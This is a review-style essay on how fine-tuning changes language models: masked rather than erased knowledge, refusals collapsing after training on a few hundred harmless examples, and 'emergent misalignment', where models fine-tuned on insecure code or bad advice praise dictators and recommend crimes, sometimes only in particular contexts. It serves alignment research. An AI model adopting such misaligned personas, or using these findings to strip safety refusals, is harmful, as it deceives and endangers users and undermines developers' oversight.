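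The researchers call such an addition a wrapper. They found that removing a few weights or neurons could make the network use its old ability again, that a linear probe could still read out the old answers, and that a little training on the old data revived the ability. These results suggest that fine-tuning masked the old ability. But the shortcut in the data made a wrapper easy to learn, and the researchers chose low learning rates, often a tenth to a thousandth of those in pretraining. Fine-tuning without such a shortcut, or at higher learning rates, might do more damage.

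In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) found reuse in a larger model, LLaMA-7B. The model read sentences such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q" and had to complete "Box F contains the". With seven boxes, a random guess would be right 14 per cent of the time. They traced the task to a circuit of 72 attention heads that finds the position of the right object in the text.

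On a task that required tracking the contents of boxes, LLaMA-7B was right 66 per cent of the time, and two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic were right 82 per cent of the time. The original model's circuit for this task had 72 attention heads. With all other heads disabled, those 72 still reached 73 and 72 per cent in the fine-tuned versions, more than the whole original model. Random sets of heads reached about 1 per cent. The fine-tuned models' full circuits had 175 heads, including roughly all of the original 72. Fine-tuning had therefore strengthened the existing circuit and added more heads to it. But arithmetic doesn't conflict with tracking boxes, so this case can't show what happens when a new objective opposes an old function.

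### Hidden and eroded knowledge

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested whether forgotten facts were really gone. They pretrained a network on invented biographies of 100,000 people and taught it to answer questions about these people. They then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, the network's accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 10 per cent.

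At many points in this training, the researchers took a copy of the network, retrained it briefly on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The two halves did not overlap, so a network that had lost the facts would have scored near zero. The copies taken during the first 150 steps all scored nearly 100 per cent, and the one taken at the end scored 96 per cent. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the network had kept the facts but lost the ability to apply them to the questions. Freezing its bottom layers during the new training raised the final accuracy on old questions from 11 to 44 per cent, while other methods that used no stored old data reached at most 22 per cent.

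Palit, Draye and colleagues explain how a network can hide facts this way in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026). They drew the answers about old and new people from separate sets, such as two lists of home towns. Recall of the old facts collapsed early in the new training, then partly returned even though those facts never reappeared in training, and finally declined slowly.

In their simplified model, the network represents the subject of each fact as

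k = √α μ + √(1 − α) e

where μ is common to all facts, e is specific to one fact, and α sets how much the facts share. Early in training on new facts, every old fact's internal representation moves at a rate of about −αδ̄, where δ̄ is the average error on the new facts. All the new answers come from one list, so the errors agree and all the representations shift towards that list. If the new answers came from both lists, the errors would largely cancel and there would be no sudden collapse.

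Suppose the network scores the right old town at 5, another old town at 3 and the best new town at 1. A shift that adds 6 to every new town's score puts the best new town first, with 7. The right old town still scores higher than the other old one, so the network still holds the fact, though its top answer no longer shows it.

The recovery comes from normalization, which rescales each representation to a fixed length. As the common shift grows, rescaling shrinks the part that distinguishes one fact from another. Once the network has learned the new facts individually, this shrinkage makes its answers about them worse, so training reverses the shift. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each old fact accumulate and cause a lasting loss.

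Palit and colleagues then looked for the same shift in OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model. Subtracting the strongest direction from the change in each weight matrix largely restored recall of the old facts, while subtracting a random direction of the same size had no effect. Without this edit, recall still recovered partly when the new facts were about invented people, but never when they were about real products and their manufacturers, apparently because the kind of product helps predict the manufacturer, so the common shift stays useful. This is the most direct evidence of masking so far, although it comes from only one pretrained model.

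In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) also restored abilities by editing the weight change, but they removed the opposite part. They applied singular value decomposition to the change in each matrix and kept only the strong terms, which for a square matrix meant those at least about 2.86 times as strong as the median. They reasoned that the strong terms carry the new task, while the many weak ones are noise that the training objective does not penalize.

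They tried this on Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, each fine-tuned on seven tasks, and tested the resulting 14 models on nine other benchmarks. In 30 of the 126 comparisons, fine-tuning lowered the score by at least 3 percentage points. The edit recovered 81 per cent of this loss on average and kept 97 per cent of the performance on the new tasks. In the worst case, training Qwen on medical questions reduced its score on school mathematics from 93.0 to 1.1 per cent, and the edit recovered 88 per cent of the loss.

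This method restores weights from the original checkpoint, so the recovery doesn't prove that the fine-tuned model still contained the abilities. It does show that much of the damage could be separated from the new learning. The contrast with Palit and colleagues suggests that the damage can lie in different parts of the weight change, depending on the model and the data. A developer who didn't know which part was responsible could remove the new skill and leave the damage.

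### Refusals that disappear after harmless training

The experiments so far concern knowledge and skills. Fine-tuning can also disrupt refusal, which is relevant to a model's goals, even when the new data contains nothing harmful. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained chat models on ordinary instructions and measured how often they then complied with harmful requests. They also tested versions of Llama with extra safety training. The last columns give scores on MMLU, the broad knowledge test, where guessing gives 25 per cent.

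| Model | Harmful compliance before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 | MMLU before | After 100 | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 68.6% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama, 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% | 66.5% | 52.5% | 30.6% |
| Llama, about 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% | 63.1% | 47.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 74.3% | 69.7% | 50.6% |

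After fine-tuning on 100 examples, Llama lost about 14 points on MMLU, so the damage went beyond its refusals, although they were the most fragile. Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability at this stage as comparatively mild, which is true of Qwen but not of Llama. With low-rank adapters, Llama's harmful compliance was 2.4 per cent after 100 examples but rose to 44.8 per cent after 5,000. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports that adapters trained on school mathematics weakened refusals, though less than harmful training data did.

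Guo and colleagues tested whether the models had lost the function by reading each layer's activity as if it were the final layer's. At each layer, they compared the scores for words that begin a refusal with the scores for words that begin a compliant answer. In the fine-tuned Llama, harmful requests still produced a refusal signal that rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance signal rose earlier and higher. This resembles an increase in b. Taking the same measurement on harmless requests would show whether the refusal signal still depends on whether a request is harmful.

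They also replaced the fine-tuned model's activity at one layer with the safe model's. At the final layer, this restored 96.9 per cent of the difference between the refusal and compliance scores. They take this as evidence that the final layer controls the switch between refusal and compliance. But almost nothing happens after the final layer, so replacing its activity would restore most of the old output no matter where in the network the change had occurred.

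Relearning took very few examples. Ten refusals were enough to return harmful compliance to zero in models that had trained on 100 harmless examples, and 50 refusals were enough in models that had trained on 5,000. Zheng and colleagues had found much the same with Llama 2. Training on ten examples that told the model to be absolutely obedient reduced its safety score from 100 per cent to zero, and training on ten refusals raised it to about 99 per cent.

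Forcing each reply to begin with an apology also helped, although it changed no weights. It reduced harmful compliance from 85.7 to 34.9 per cent in the Llama version with 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent in the version with about 10,000. An opening apology makes a refusal likely in almost any language model, so this result is weaker evidence that the models retained a safety function. A comparison with a model that had never learned to refuse would strengthen both the apology test and the relearning test.

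Abro and Tahir's edit also helped restore the models' original refusal behaviour, without any safety data. Training Llama on a pronoun puzzle reduced its refusals of harmful requests from 88.0 to 75.5 per cent, and the edit raised them to 84.0. Training Qwen on another question-answering task made it too cautious, raising its refusals of safe requests from 2.8 to 15.6 per cent, and the edit reduced them to 4.0. But the edit made one Qwen model worse at refusing harmful requests. It refused 95.0 per cent of them originally, 99.5 after fine-tuning and 91.5 after the edit.

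Together, these results suggest that fine-tuning masks or reweights earlier behaviour rather than erasing it completely, at least after short training. Probes that compare harmful with harmless requests before and after fine-tuning could help distinguish between these explanations.

### Emergent misalignment

A model that has stopped refusing still does only what users ask. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found a different change when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in reply to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. This behaviour largely disappeared when the same code came with an explanation that it was for a security course, so the code alone did not cause it. Betley and colleagues found misalignment in 20 per cent of answers to eight selected questions and 6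 per cent of answers to a broader set of 48, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026).

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect by fine-tuning models on bad advice about health, law, car repair and other subjects. It also occurred in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse, so the loss of refusals can't be the whole explanation.

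Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model before and after fine-tuning. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature that became more active after fine-tuning responded mainly to speech by morally questionable characters in the pretraining data. Adding this feature to the original model's activity produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activity reduced them. Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, or personas, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters likely to give them. Those characters also behave badly in other situations, so the misalignment extends beyond the kind of answers used in fine-tuning.

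In this explanation, fine-tuning reuses functions the model already has and changes their weighting, which is why a simple reward can cause such a broad change without the model having to build a new function. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening individual features made up to 62 per cent of answers misaligned. Fine-tuning also weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant.

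Nadaf tested whether the structure exists in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before fine-tuning. The model read the same answer twice, once after an instruction that presented the speaker as reckless and once after one that presented the speaker as careful. The differences in internal activity between the two readings gave a few directions for each of four subjects, and these overlapped about 650 times as much as random directions would.

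Removing these directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions reduced them only to 27.5 per cent. Adding the directions to the original model made up to 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned. These results are strong evidence that fine-tuning used a structure the model already had. But removing the directions also eliminated the narrow bad advice the model was supposed to learn, so it may have left the model unable to represent a bad adviser.

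Removing the directions after fine-tuning eliminated only 36 per cent of the misalignment. Three attempts to edit the disposition out of the weights also failed. In one edited model, the misalignment returned when Nadaf added as much of the signal as had produced it before the edit. The evidence comes from one model, and Nadaf's models trained on insecure code gave no more misaligned answers than those trained on the educational version. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still describes the cause of the broad effect as contested.

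The good behaviour also seems to survive misaligned fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on secure code, and after about 120 examples only 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5 per cent. Although the health advice removed the broad misalignment, the model trained on it was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code.

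*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason for caution about such fast recoveries. In its experiments, a few good examples at first seemed to remove misalignment almost immediately, largely because the answers differed in length. When the lengths matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Wang and colleagues' data may not have had the same flaw, but relearning tests should control for length and format.

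*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes the experiments that show selection by context most clearly. Researchers diluted the bad data with good data, trained the models on harmless data afterwards, or added instructions during training that made the bad answers seem expected. The resulting models looked safe on general questions but remained misaligned on prompts that resembled the bad training data. An ordinary network can therefore keep two conflicting ways of behaving, even if no developer has copied a component or built a gate. We can't tell from the behaviour alone whether each has its own components or both share the same ones.

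### The reachability argument

Gene duplication suggests a reason why the structure of a network might affect which goals it can acquire. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Gradient training changes a network by small steps that lower the loss.
2. If one component serves two goals, it may settle at a compromise that no small step improves.
3. If the network has a separable copy of the component, small steps can specialize the copy for the new goal while the original continues to serve the old one.
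4. Spare or separable components therefore enlarge the set of goals that training can reach while older goals persist.

The first premise is roughly true by design, but it overstates how restricted real training is. Each batch of data gives only an estimate of the gradient, and a large step can cross a small rise in the loss. In reinforcement learning, a different limit may matter more, because a model can't gain reward for pursuing a goal if it never happens to act in a way that serves it.

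Networks can compromise between two goals. In the experiments on shared capacity, small models could not reach a low loss in both English and Spanish. But a compromise requires training that rewards both goals. Plain fine-tuning rewards only the new goal, so a copy is needed more to preserve the old goal than to reach the new one.

Large networks may also rarely get stuck. Training is stuck only if the loss rises in every direction, and more weights provide more possible ways out. If each direction had an independent chance of one half of leading upward, the chance that 20 directions all did so would be

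(1/2)²⁰ ≈ 1 in a million

Directions in a real network aren't independent, so this only illustrates why a problem in a network with one or two weights may disappear in one with billions.

There is little direct evidence on whether training gets stuck between goals. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to see whether a model could learn a narrow task equally well while behaving better elsewhere. They found no strong examples. Their experiments don't show whether a better solution existed that training couldn't reach, which would fit the idea that training gets stuck, or whether no such solution was available to these models.

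The third premise has mathematical support, since in the bump example two copies of a unit could escape a minimum that trapped a single unit. But the copies must first differ slightly, and if the goals conflict, the network also needs a gate.

Another objection is that reuse requires less change to the network. In the refusal example, raising b changes one number, while a separate evaluator would have to learn to judge requests from scratch. Gradient training follows the steepest reduction in the loss, so it will probably use a strong existing function before it builds a new one. The entity-tracking circuit and the persona features both fit this, and two-function enzymes are a biological parallel. But reuse may be only the first stage, and a network could still separate the functions later if sharing them kept hurting performance. Nobody has measured how much sharing hurts performance for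 goal-relevant functions in a large model.

The conclusion is almost trivial if it concerns only what a network can represent, because a larger network can do everything a smaller one can by setting its extra weights to zero. But training may not find such an arrangement, and it also has to preserve the old goal along the way. Models with spare capacity still forgot when trained without replay. The models that are misaligned only in some contexts show that old and new behaviors can coexist, but attributing this to spare or separable components is an inference.

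To test this directly, researchers could take networks of different widths that perform equally well and train each to pursue a new goal in one context. They would then check whether the old goal persisted in other contexts and whether removing some components eliminated one goal but not the other. If the argument is right, wider networks would more often keep both goals, each in different components. If they kept both in shared components, the goals could coexist without anything like a second gene copy.

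### The benefit and the risk of retention

Retention is useful when the old behaviour is the safe one. A developer who fine-tunes a chat model and finds that it no longer refuses harmful requests may be able to restore the refusals with ten to fifty examples, which is far less work than repeating the original safety training.

The same persistence is a risk when the old behaviour is unwanted. Jain and colleagues warned that if safety training only adds a wrapper around a harmful ability, later training on an unrelated subject may remove the wrapper. Tests can also miss a tendency that is still too weak to affect the answers. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the persona feature became more active when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, even though the misalignment score was still zero.

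A fix that seems to remove an unwanted behaviour may instead have moved it to another context. Developers can check for this by testing the repaired model on prompts that closely resemble the data that caused the problem. They can also measure whether the behaviour returns after fewer training examples than the original model needed to learn it.
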